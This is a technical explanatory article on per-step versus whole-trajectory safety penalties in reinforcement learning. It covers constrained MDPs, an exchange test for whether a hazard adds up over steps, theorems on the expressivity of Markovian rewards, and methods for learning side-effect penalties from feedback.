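# Per-step and whole-trajectory safety penalties in reinforcement learning

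## States, trajectories and safety penalties

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the software that steers a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An agent that pursues reward alone may break things along the way. A common remedy is a safety penalty, a number measuring harm that the designer either subtracts from the reward or keeps below a limit. Most methods give each step of a run its own penalty and add these up. The sum is a fair measure of harm for a robot that knocks into shelves, because two knocks do roughly twice the damage of one. Other harms depend on how often something has happened, for how long, or in what order. For example, a dose of painkiller at noon can be safe for one patient but dangerous for another who took the same dose at eleven, and a penalty that depends only on the noon dose is the same for both.

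### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. A *state* $s$ in $S$ describes the situation at one moment, for example where a robot is and what time it is. An *action* $a$ in $A$ is something the agent can do in that state. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$, and the *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

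A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. One run under a policy produces a *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$, the full sequence of states and actions. Transitions are random, and the policy often is too, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. Researchers therefore rank policies by expected total reward, which is the average over all the trajectories a policy can produce.

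The last item in the tuple, $\gamma$, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *Discounting* multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts as about 3.5. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end, but it is a poor fit for safety because the same damage counts for less the later it happens. If a task ends after a fixed number of steps, designers can add up the undiscounted values instead, as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for both reward and cost.

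A state has the *Markov property* if it and the current action contain everything from the past that matters for what comes next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) treats this as a requirement on the choice of state, not on the process itself. In chess, for example, the arrangement of pieces is almost enough to serve as the state. But a player may castle only if the king and rook have not yet moved, which the arrangement alone does not show, so a chess program must also store the castling rights.

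### Limiting the expected cost

Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, the cost $c(s,a)$, and puts a ceiling on it. The result is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and call the prevalent formalism of the field. In the finite form that Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, use, the problem is

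$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d .$$

The goal in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit $d$. A designer who cares about several hazards can give each its own cost function and limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adopts the CMDP because it is flexible in this way and generalises several other notions of safety.

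The limit applies to an average. Suppose each collision costs 1 and $d = 0.1$. A policy that collides once in every tenth run meets the limit, and so does a policy that collides ten times in every hundredth run. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses the example of a plant with a maximum temperature to show that a CMDP gives a statistical guarantee over many episodes but does not rule out individual violations. Designers who cannot accept a single violation impose the constraint at every step instead, often with a separate safety filter that blocks unsafe actions.

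A limit on cost and a penalty on reward are closely related. Many CMDP algorithms replace the reward with $r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$, where the weight $\lambda$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy stays within it. This is why researchers use "cost" and "penalty" interchangeably, and why a flaw in $c$ affects both the limit and the penalty.

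In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) point out two assumptions in the CMDP formula, one of which is that the designer knows the cost function. The formula needs a cost for every state and action, and they see no reason why these costs should be easier to choose than rewards, where mistakes are a familiar cause of unintended behaviour. A warehouse manager may know that a crushed parcel is worse than a scuffed one without knowing whether it is four times worse or forty.

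The other assumption is additivity: the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its steps. It can fail even when the designer knows the harm to the last digit. Take a contract that fixes a fine of exactly 10 for the second late delivery in a week and nothing for the first. If the state shows only the present delivery, no fixed charge per late delivery gives 0 for one and 10 for two. Compare a floor on which every metre of scratch is equally bad but nobody has worked out the price of a metre. Asking more people would settle the price of the scratches. It would do nothing for the fine, because the per-delivery charge that the formula calls for does not exist. (A designer can test for this by swapping the endings of two runs that meet in the same state.)

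Some ordinary safety rules are not sums of per-step costs. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the restriction to expected cumulative cost a major limitation of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), because many applications require the highest cost along a trajectory to stay under a threshold. If the limit is 100 degrees, a machine that runs at 60 degrees for three steps stays within it, while one that runs at 20, 20 and 110 does not, even though the first has the larger total (180 against 150). *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) expresses the requirement to stay inside a safe region for a whole trajectory as a product of indicators, one per step, each equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The first exit sets the product to zero and later exits don't change it, whereas a sum would count every exit.

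### Markovian relative to a state description

The safe-region rule can be written as a sum of per-step penalties if the state includes a flag that records whether the agent has already left the region. The penalty is 1 for the first exit, which sets the flag, and 0 for any later exit. The total is then 1 for every run that leaves the region and 0 for every run that stays inside, as the rule requires. Adding the flag changes the description of the agent's situation but not the hazard.

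"Markovian" is therefore a property of a penalty relative to a chosen state description. A penalty $C(\tau)$ on whole runs is Markovian for a given description if there is some function $c$ such that

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)$$

for every trajectory that can occur. A hazard is *history-dependent* for a description if its occurrence depends on earlier steps that the current state does not record. The same hazard can be history-dependent in one description and Markovian in another, and a bare claim that some danger "is non-Markovian" is incomplete until it names the state.

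At the extreme, a designer could make every hazard Markovian by letting the state be the entire history so far and applying the whole penalty at the last step, when the state contains everything that has happened. But the state space would then grow enormously with the length of the run. A useful state description lies somewhere between the bare task state and the full history, depending on which past events matter for the harm.

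### Negative side effects

Designers usually choose a state to suit the task, often before anyone has thought of the harm, so much of the research on history-dependent hazards concerns *negative side effects*. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines these as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it. The problem appeared only after the product reached homes where people lie on the floor. Such effects can occur even without a bad objective, because the agent's model of the task leaves out something that its actions affect.

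Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) formally define side effects in terms of trajectories in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. A function $N(\zeta, E)$ gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows trajectory $\zeta$ in environment $E$, and a second function assigns the trajectory a penalty that depends on the user's tolerance. A *Markovian* side effect is the special case in which the trajectory is a single state and action, so the effect appears as soon as the agent has acted. Their method for learning penalties from feedback covers this case, but they acknowledge that it cannot handle a penalty that does not split into additive parts.

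*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) addresses the harder case, in which the right penalty depends on what happened earlier in the trajectory. In its example, a self-driving car has to reach its destination quickly while obeying traffic rules, and its state contains the information needed for that task. Driving fast through a puddle saves time but splashes anyone nearby, which the user may tolerate occasionally but not repeatedly. The state doesn't record how many puddles the car has already driven through at speed. The car can therefore be in the same state before its first splash as before its fifth, and a per-step penalty will be the same both times.

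In the simulated version of this task, the state consists of the car's position, its speed, and two yes-or-no entries for whether there is a puddle and whether there is a pedestrian. A slow move has a cost of 2 and a fast move has a cost of 1, so driving fast lowers the total cost. The side effect is mild if the car drives fast through puddles, with no pedestrians nearby, for more than 25 per cent of its route, and severe if it does so near pedestrians. The 25 per cent rule cannot be applied at a single puddle because the length of the route isn't known until the car arrives.

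Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) used a very similar driving task but penalized each splash separately, with a penalty of 5 for an ordinary puddle and 10 for one with pedestrians nearby. This penalty is Markovian if the state includes speed, puddles and pedestrians. The physical events are the same in both studies, but the judgement of how bad they are applies to each splash in this one and to the whole journey in the other. A designer has to agree with the people who bear the harm on which judgement to use before asking whether the state is good enough. If those people object only from the $k$-th splash onwards, adding a splash counter to the state makes the hazard Markovian again.

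Srivastava and colleagues say that many real-world domains have non-Markovian side effects of this kind. They give examples but no count, so how common these hazards are remains open. But they argue persuasively that the features that determine the harm are often irrelevant to the task, so a designer focused on the task had no reason to record them.

A state can also lack information about the present. In one experiment, Saisubramanian and colleagues had a robot push a box across a room with a rug. They trained its penalty model without the type of floor surface, leaving only whether the robot was pushing the box. Pushing over the rug and pushing over bare floor then had identical descriptions, so the feedback on them could conflict, and the robot became worse at avoiding the damage. A floor sensor would supply the missing information. The puddle case requires memory, because a sensor pointed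 at the street can't detect how many puddles a car has already driven through.

### A delivery robot with two aisles

The same difficulty arises in a two-step task with numbers small enough to check by hand. A delivery robot works in a building with a hot aisle and a cool aisle that both start and end at one junction.

1. At step 1 chance sends the robot through the hot aisle or the cool aisle, with probability 1/2 each. Either way it returns to the junction.
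2. At step 2 the robot chooses an aisle. The hot aisle earns a reward of 3 and the cool aisle a reward of 1.
3. Two hot passes in one run cause damage worth 10, measured in the same units as reward. One hot pass is harmless.
4. At the junction the state records only location and time.

Four trajectories are possible:

| Step 1 (chance) | Step 2 (robot's choice) | Reward at step 2 | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
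| hot | hot | 3 | 10 |
| hot | cool | 1 | 0 |
| cool | hot | 3 | 0 |
| cool | cool | 1 | 0 |

While the robot is in an aisle, its location shows which aisle it is in. Once it returns to the junction, the state is "junction, step 2" in all four cases. This state is sufficient for the task of moving through the building, because the aisle from step 1 affects only the damage, not where the robot can go next or what it earns there.

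The designer can include the damage in the robot's objective in three ways. A *per-step penalty* assigns a fixed amount $c(s,a)$ to each pass, for example one amount for the hot aisle at step 1 and another at step 2, and sums these amounts. It fits the CMDP formula without changes. A *trajectory-level penalty* $C(\tau)$ is applied after the run ends and assigns 10 to the run with two hot passes and 0 to the other three. Low and colleagues use a similar method, which limits the share of runs in which a side effect occurs. An *expanded state* adds a memory variable $m$ to the original state, so that the penalty at each step is $c(s,m,a)$. For the robot, $m$ can be a flag that shows whether it went through the hot aisle at step 1. For hazards that can't be specified in advance, Srivastava and colleagues learn the memory from data as a finite-state controller.

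## Testing whether a hazard adds up over steps

The exchange test can show with four runs that no per-step cost adds up to a given penalty on whole runs. Trying per-step costs one at a time cannot rule them all out, because there are infinitely many.

### Swapping the endings of two runs

Let $F(\tau)$ be the harm that a designer wants to penalise in run $\tau$. Take two runs that are in the same state at the same time, and cut both at that point. One run then consists of a history $h_1$ and an ending $k_1$, and the other of a history $h_2$ and an ending $k_2$. What can happen next depends only on the state and the actions, so either ending could have followed either history, and $h_1k_2$ and $h_2k_1$ are possible runs too. If $F$ is a sum of per-step costs, then

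$$F(h_1k_1) + F(h_2k_2) = F(h_1k_2) + F(h_2k_1).$$

Both sides contain the same steps, since swapping the endings only regroups them. Because the runs meet at the same time, each step also keeps its position in the run. The equation therefore holds even when the per-step penalty changes with time or has a fixed discount factor. If the two sides differ for even one choice of runs, no per-step penalty sums to $F$.

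The delivery robot can reach the junction through the hot aisle or the cool aisle. The hot-hot and cool-cool runs have a combined damage of 10. Swapping the parts of these runs after the junction produces hot-cool and cool-hot runs, which have a combined damage of 0. Any per-step penalty would have the same total for both pairs, so none can reproduce the damage.

The table applies the test to this hazard and three others. In the first two rows, the agent either enters a forbidden zone once or stays out of it during each half of a run. In the third, a patient receives either 6 or 2 units of a drug in each half. The state at the midpoint does not record earlier visits or doses.

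| Penalty | Matching halves | Halves swapped | Balances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every visit to the zone | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | yes |
| 1 if the run enters the zone at all | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | no |
| 1 if the total dose exceeds 10 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | no |
| 10 for two hot passes | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | no |

The direction of an imbalance shows whether a flat penalty per visit would overcount or undercount repeated visits. When any entry counts as the harm, the matching halves have the smaller total because a second visit adds nothing to the first, so a flat penalty would overcount. With the dose limit and the hot aisle, the second exposure does all the damage. The matching halves then have the larger total, and a flat penalty would undercount.

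A single imbalance shows that a hazard is not additive, but an exchange can balance even when the hazard is not additive. For example, with half-runs of 3 and 2 units, every combination stays well below the dose limit of 10, so all four penalties are 0 and the exchange balances. A designer who tested only small doses would wrongly conclude that the hazard is additive.

### When every exchange balances

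If all runs have the same finite length and every possible exchange balances, then $F$ is a sum of per-step costs. The proof constructs these costs. We write a run as $s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, a_T, s_{T+1}$, where $s_{T+1}$ is the state after the last action.

1. For every state $s$ that the agent can occupy at time $t$, pick one possible ending and call it the reference ending $r_t(s)$. Any choice will do. At time $T+1$ the run is over, so the reference ending is empty.

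2. Take any history $h$ that reaches $s$ at time $t$, and define the cost of the step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ as
$$c_t(s,a,s') = F\big(h\,a\,s'\,r_{t+1}(s')\big) - F\big(h\,r_t(s)\big).$$
This is the change in harm when the agent takes the step and then follows the reference ending from $s'$, compared with following the reference ending from $s$ straight away.

3. Check that the choice of $h$ makes no difference. Let $h'$ be another history that reaches $s$ at time $t$, and let $k$ stand for the ending $a\,s'\,r_{t+1}(s')$. The exchange of $k$ with $r_t(s)$ balances, so
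$$F(h\,k) - F\big(h\,r_t(s)\big) = F(h'\,k) - F\big(h'\,r_t(s)\big).$$

4. Add up the costs along a run $\tau$. If $h_t$ is the part of the run up to $s_t$, the cost at time $t$ is $F(h_{t+1}\,r_{t+1}(s_{t+1})) - F(h_t\,r_t(s_t))$. Each term cancels against its neighbour, except at the two ends:
$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = F(\tau) - F\big(s_0\,r_0(s_0)\big).$$

The leftover term depends only on the starting state, so the designer can add it to the cost of the first step. For the delivery robot, the construction fails at point 3. If the reference path to the junction runs through the cool aisle, a hot pass at step 2 has a cost of 10 after one history and 0 after the other.

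The costs in this proof depend on the time and on the next state. A penalty of 5 for a hot pass at step 2 and nothing for one at step 1 passes the test, but a cost function can represent it only if it takes the time as an input. The dependence on the next state matters less, because a designer who needs a cost of the form $c(s,a)$ can average over the possible next states. This leaves every policy's expected total unchanged, although the totals for individual runs may change.

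Refuting additivity is much easier than certifying it. For each meeting point, a designer could draw up a table of $F$ with a row for every history and a column for every ending. The exchanges all balance if every entry is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. With $m$ histories and $n$ endings, the designer can check this with $(m-1)(n-1)$ exchanges by comparing each entry with one fixed row and one fixed column. Ten two-way choices before the meeting point and ten after it require over a million exchanges. In practice, a designer would look for an imbalance where repetition, duration or order seems to matter, and argue for additivity from how the harm comes about.

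### The test as a choice between two gambles

People often find it easier to compare outcomes than to put numbers on them. Halving both sides of the exchange equation turns it into a comparison of two coin tosses. One coin leads to $h_1k_1$ or $h_2k_2$, and the other leads to $h_1k_2$ or $h_2k_1$. If the harm is additive, both coins have the same expected harm, so a person who judges by expected harm has no reason to prefer either. With the dose limit, one coin gives the patient an overdose half the time and the other never does. No per-step penalty can represent the judgement of someone who prefers the coin that never causes an overdose.

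*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) builds a theory of reward on comparisons like this one. It starts from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A person who satisfies them chooses between gambles as if maximising the expected value of some utility. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness), has no circular preferences (transitivity), ignores whatever two gambles have in common (independence), and finds any middling outcome exactly as good as some gamble between a better and a worse one (continuity). The axioms allow the utility of a run to depend on the run in any way.

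Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh then add an additivity axiom. Suppose two gambles each contain, with the same probability, a run that reaches state $s$ by the same history. Replacing that history in both gambles with another that ends in $s$ must not change which gamble the person prefers. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a run is an undiscounted sum of rewards for each state, action and next state. Unlike the costs in the proof above, which may vary with time, these rewards do not, but the preferences have to cover finite runs of every length.

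Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a more general axiom to find out when Sutton's reward hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. They first note that the four standard axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, because the reward for a step can then be the change in utility that the step brings about. For a reward that depends only on the latest step they add *temporal γ-indifference*. In its simplest form, with no discounting, two histories are equally likely, and the person does not care which of them has an extra step $t$ placed in front of it. The general form gives each kind of step its own discount factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if their utility has the form

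$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$, and an empty history has utility 0.

This form covers one of the three hazards that failed the exchange test. If any entry into a zone counts as harm 1, the designer can give each entry step utility $-1$ and discount factor 0, and every other step utility 0 and discount factor 1. The first entry then cancels all later penalties, so a run that enters the zone has utility $-1$ however often it returns. The designer must apply this discount only to the penalty, because task rewards still count after an entry. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh study a similar form, in which each step multiplies all later rewards, but they require multipliers greater than zero, which rules out the discount factor of 0 used here.

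No discount factor $\gamma$ gives the right utility in the two-aisle example. One hot pass is harmless, so $r(\text{hot}) = 0$, and a later hot pass on its own also has utility 0. The formula therefore gives two hot passes a utility of $0 + \gamma \cdot 0 = 0$, when it should be $-10$. The formula fails for the dose limit in the same way, since 6 units are harmless on their own.

The standard axioms are open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode a goal only if none of the outcomes are incomparable or incommensurable. A hospital that refuses to weigh an injury against any amount of saved time has no break-even probability between them, so these theorems don't apply to its preferences, whether or not those preferences are additive over time.

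### Reproducing the harm, ranking policies and finding the best one

A per-step penalty may still manage a hazard that fails the exchange test, because the penalty may not need to match $F$ exactly. It might be enough for the penalty to rank policies as $F$ does, or only to lead to the same best policy.

Suppose the harm is the square of the number of visits to a zone, so that 0, 1 and 2 visits cause harm of 0, 1 and 4. The exchange fails because runs with 2 and 0 visits have a total harm of 4, while two runs with 1 visit each have a total harm of 2. A penalty of 1 per visit still ranks any two runs correctly. It also ranks policies correctly if the environment and policies are deterministic, but it may not if either is random. For example, a policy that makes zero or two visits with equal probability has the same expected penalty as one that always makes one visit, but its expected harm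 is 2 instead of 1.

A per-step penalty can also produce the correct best policy but rank the other policies badly. Suppose a pump gives a large dose (6 units) or a small one (2 units) in the morning and again in the evening. The benefit equals the total number of units, a total above 10 causes harm of 20, and the state records only the time of day. The designer tries a penalty of 5 for a large evening dose.

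| Morning and evening dose | Benefit minus true harm | Benefit minus per-step charge |
|---|---|---|
| large, large | −8 | 7 |
| large, small | 8 | 8 |
| small, large | 8 | 3 |
| small, small | 4 | 4 |

The charge makes "large, small" the best policy, and no policy is better by the true measure. But the overdose comes second, one point behind, so a training run that stops slightly short of the best policy could end with the most harmful one. Other charges would not remove the problem entirely. If "large, small" is the only best policy, a large morning dose must score higher than a small one when the evening dose is small. In a sum, the morning dose contributes the same amount whatever the evening dose is, so "large, large" must also score higher than "small, large".

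In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a task as an order on all policies, mainly because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so a reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They also show that if a task only specifies the best policy, the question of whether a reward can express it is nearly trivial. For any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, a designer can make it the only optimal policy by rewarding that action and punishing all others. But to write such a reward, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state.

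Even this construction doesn't work when the best behaviour requires memory. The delivery robot does best by alternating between the hot and cool aisles, but its state at the junction is the same whichever aisle it took last. For any Markovian reward, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the alternating policy can at best tie with it. Bowling and colleagues describe a case with the same structure, in which an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1, and is penalised for variance. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should always choose the opposite of what it received.

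### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study tasks that a designer states without a reward, as a set of acceptable policies, an order on policies or an order on trajectories. They show that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markovian reward captures. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markovian reward ranks these four above all the others.

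The simplest counterexample from Abel and colleagues is another form of the exchange test. An agent passes through two states and has the same two actions in each. A run is good if the agent takes different actions in the two states and bad if it takes the same action in both. Under any Markovian reward, the two good runs have the same combined reward as the two bad runs, so the good runs cannot both score higher than the bad ones. They show that changing the discount factor or the transition function does not fix this. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of temporal γ-indifference.

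Whether a per-step penalty is enough depends largely on how strictly the designer defines success. Abel and colleagues consider the same two states and two actions, but now the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both states. No reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse. But a lower reward for the second action in each state ranks all three above the unacceptable one. For the pump, penalising every large dose gives the overdose the largest total penalty, but a single large dose, which is harmless, still receives half that penalty.

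Abel and colleagues give an algorithm for finding such rewards for each of the three kinds of task. For an order on trajectories, the unknowns are the rewards for each state and action. The return of a run is a weighted sum of these unknowns, so each statement that one run is better than another becomes a linear inequality. A linear program then searches for the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest margin. If the margin is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards, and otherwise it reports that none exist. The linear program takes polynomial time, but the number of runs to compare can grow exponentially with their length. The polynomial running time also depends on allowing rewards to take any real value. If a designer allows only a fixed, finite set of values, the corresponding problem for policies is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

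They used the version of the test for acceptable policies to estimate how common the failures are, drawing 200 random sets of policies for each setting in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is evidence that the failures also occur outside contrived cases, but it is weak evidence about real hazards, since people do not choose safety rules at random.

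Skalse and Abate study three classes of task instead of individual counterexamples. The first is *multi-objective* tasks, where the designer has several rewards and a rule for trading them off. They prove that a single Markovian reward can rank policies the same way as the rule only if the rule amounts to maximising a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. This excludes the rule "maximise reward as long as safety reaches a threshold", except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

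A constrained Markov decision process limits the expected total of a cost that adds up over steps. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options in the same proportion with a third should not change which is preferred. There may therefore be no fixed penalty that ranks policies as the constraint does. Suppose the limit on expected collisions is 0.1. A policy with reward 1 and no collisions is then preferable to one with reward 5 and 0.15 expected collisions. If each is mixed half and half with doing nothing, which has no reward and no collisions, the riskier mixture has 0.075 expected collisions. That is within the limit, and its reward of 2.5 beats the other's 0.5, so the preference reverses.

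*Risk-sensitive* tasks are the second class. A risk-averse investor maximises the expected value of a curved function of money, such as its logarithm. A designer might similarly want a reward whose total is a curved function of the original total. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and both totals must rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order. Under these conditions, the new total can only be the original multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

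The theorem counts sequences that the environment makes impossible, and excluding them can change the result. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a suitable reward can produce any transformation of the total. The exchange test explains why, since different histories in a tree never meet in the same state and so have no endings to swap. They consider this exception unimportant in practice because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to another one.

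The third class, *modal* tasks, concerns what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express such a rule, for example by penalising every state from which there is no way back. This hazard passes the exchange test, since the present state determines the penalty. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses the rule in all environments, unless the rule does not really depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for their own kinds of task: each of several environments may have a reward that works, even if no single reward works in all of them. Adding memory of the past would not help, because the designer lacks knowledge of the environment.

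These results rest on different assumptions, which determine whether they apply to a given safety problem:

| Source | What the designer states | Environment | What the reward may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | acceptable policies, or an order on policies or on runs of fixed length | known and finite, with a fixed start state and discount factor; deterministic policies | state, action and next state |
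| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | preferences between gambles on finite runs | Markovian transitions, countably many states | state, action and next state |
| Bowling and colleagues | preferences between gambles on finite histories | any, including non-Markovian; finitely many observations and actions | latest observation and action, with a discount factor that may depend on them |
| Skalse and Abate | an order on policies, or on infinite runs for risk | Markovian, with a fixed discount factor | state and action |

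In all of them, the designer's description of the situation is fixed before we ask whether the hazard adds up over steps. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does, and the axioms then apply to the designer's observations. A supervisor who counts hot passes can therefore assign a Markovian penalty that the robot could not compute, because it sees only the junction.

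None of these theorems measures how much harm results from using a per-step penalty where no exact one exists. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the worst-case loss from such an approximation is bounded.

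## Fitting a per-step penalty: where it is enough and where it fails

Even when a hazard fails the exchange test, a designer has good reasons to try a per-step penalty first. The main one is that it makes planning cheap. *Dynamic programming* works backwards from the end of a task and stores, for each state, the lowest expected cost that the agent can still achieve from there:

$$V_t(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\,c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

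With a per-step penalty, one number per state is enough because the agent's later moves can't change the penalties it has already incurred. On a 15 × 15 grid with four moves and 20 steps, the calculation covers 225 × 4 × 20 = 18,000 combinations of position, move and time. Comparing whole sequences of moves would require checking $4^{20}$, or over a trillion. This shortcut doesn't work for a whole-trajectory penalty when the best next move depends on how the agent reached its current state.

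Per-step penalties also suit the way people give feedback. Someone who sees a robot push a box over a rug can object immediately, which makes it clear which action did the damage. If they object only at the end of the run, any of several hundred steps could be the cause. A label on one action also applies whenever the same situation recurs, so a few labels can cover many steps.

### Learning from feedback on single actions

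Saisubramanian and colleagues designed their method for robots already at work, whose users have discovered a side effect that the designer missed. The robot keeps its original task reward and learns the penalty as a separate function $R_N(s,a)$. It collects feedback, trains a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict the penalty for situations nobody has labelled, and then plans again using both functions. They compare five sources of feedback:

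| Feedback | What the robot receives | What it infers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | the exact penalty for a randomly chosen state and action | that penalty | people rarely know the exact figure |
| Approval | yes or no for a randomly chosen state and action | 0 for yes, a fixed penalty $k$ for no | strict approval treats mild and severe harm alike, and lenient approval misses mild harm |
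| Corrections | a person stops the robot and names an acceptable action | $k$ for every other action in that state | constant supervision, and some of the other actions may be harmless |
| Demonstrations | complete runs of the task by a person | $k$ wherever the robot's own plan differs | no information about states the person did not visit |
| Exploration | penalties from a simulator as the robot tries random actions | those penalties | the designer must already have put the penalty into the simulator |

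The robot's task and its side effects often have different units, such as seconds and dirty rugs. To avoid setting an exchange rate, they use a *lexicographic* objective, which puts the task first. The planner finds the best expected task reward and then, among the policies that fall short of it by no more than a *slack* $\delta$, looks for the one with the smallest side-effect penalty. In each state it keeps only the actions that satisfy

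$$\max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,\delta,$$

where $Q_1(s,a)$ is the expected discounted task reward if the robot takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. A loss of $(1-\gamma)\delta$ at every step, discounted, adds up to at most $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a slack of 10, each action may give up 0.5.

A user can choose the slack or let an algorithm find the smallest slack that avoids the side effect entirely. The algorithm solves the task twice, the second time with every harmful action disabled, and uses the difference in expected reward as the slack. If the shortest route takes 20 seconds and the shortest route around the rug takes 23, the slack is 3 seconds. If every route crosses the rug, the side effect is unavoidable and the user has to decide how much delay to accept.

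Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this on box-pushing and driving tasks on 15 × 15 grids. When the side effect was avoidable, 500 random queries or strict approvals reduced it substantially, and corrections needed fewer samples. Demonstrations did not always reduce it, even in larger numbers. For box-pushing problems where every route caused a side effect, they set the slack at 15 per cent of the expected task cost. Strict approval did worse on these problems because the robot had to choose between mild and severe harm, and the labels did not distinguish them.

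Fitting the penalty took little data partly because the penalty is simple. In the driving task, the three features for speed, puddles and pedestrians have only eight combinations. A penalty that depended on dozens of features would need many more labels.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), a conference paper on the same method, states the central assumption that the side effect must correlate with features in the robot's state. The correlation can be indirect. A robot that does not sense floor surfaces can still learn to avoid a rug if its state includes its position, because the rug stays in one place, although what it learns will not apply in another room. No feature in the robot's state correlates with the number of past splashes, even indirectly.

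### Learning from labels on whole runs

People often know that a run went badly but not which step was to blame. A designer can still fit a per-step cost $\hat c$ to their judgements by assuming that each judgement reflects a sum. The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns a difference in total cost into a probability:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ is judged worse than } \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau_1)-\hat C(\tau_2))}}, \qquad \hat C(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

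Training adjusts $\hat c$ until these probabilities match the judgements. Each judgement is evidence only about total penalties, so the runs must vary enough to separate the penalties of individual steps. If a robot brakes hard before every collision and at no other time, its runs don't show whether people object to the braking or the collision.

In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) fit a cost to 50 runs known to be unsafe and 200 unlabelled runs, some of them safe. An unlabelled run may be just as bad as a labelled one, so training the cost to rate single labelled runs as worse would often be a mistake. Their algorithm instead compares the average costs of two bags of $K$ runs, one drawn from each set. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled runs is safe, the unlabelled bag contains at least one safe run with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 0.05 with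 one run per bag and more than 0.998 with the 128 they use. They conclude that the unsafe bag has the higher average cost with the same probability, but this depends on their assumption that all unsafe runs cost about the same. One safe run in 128 barely changes the average, and ordinary variation among the other 127 could easily outweigh it.

The agent then learns by imitating the unlabelled runs, giving more weight to those with a low learned cost. Burnwal and colleagues measured how far the agent's cost exceeded that of an agent trained on the true rewards and costs. In four of six simulated tasks, their agent had a lower cost than any rival. For a swimming robot with a speed limit, the excess was 10, compared with 60 for the best rival. In a task where the robot circles close to a boundary, the excess was 39, compared with 5 for a rival that learns from comparisons between runs without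 bags.

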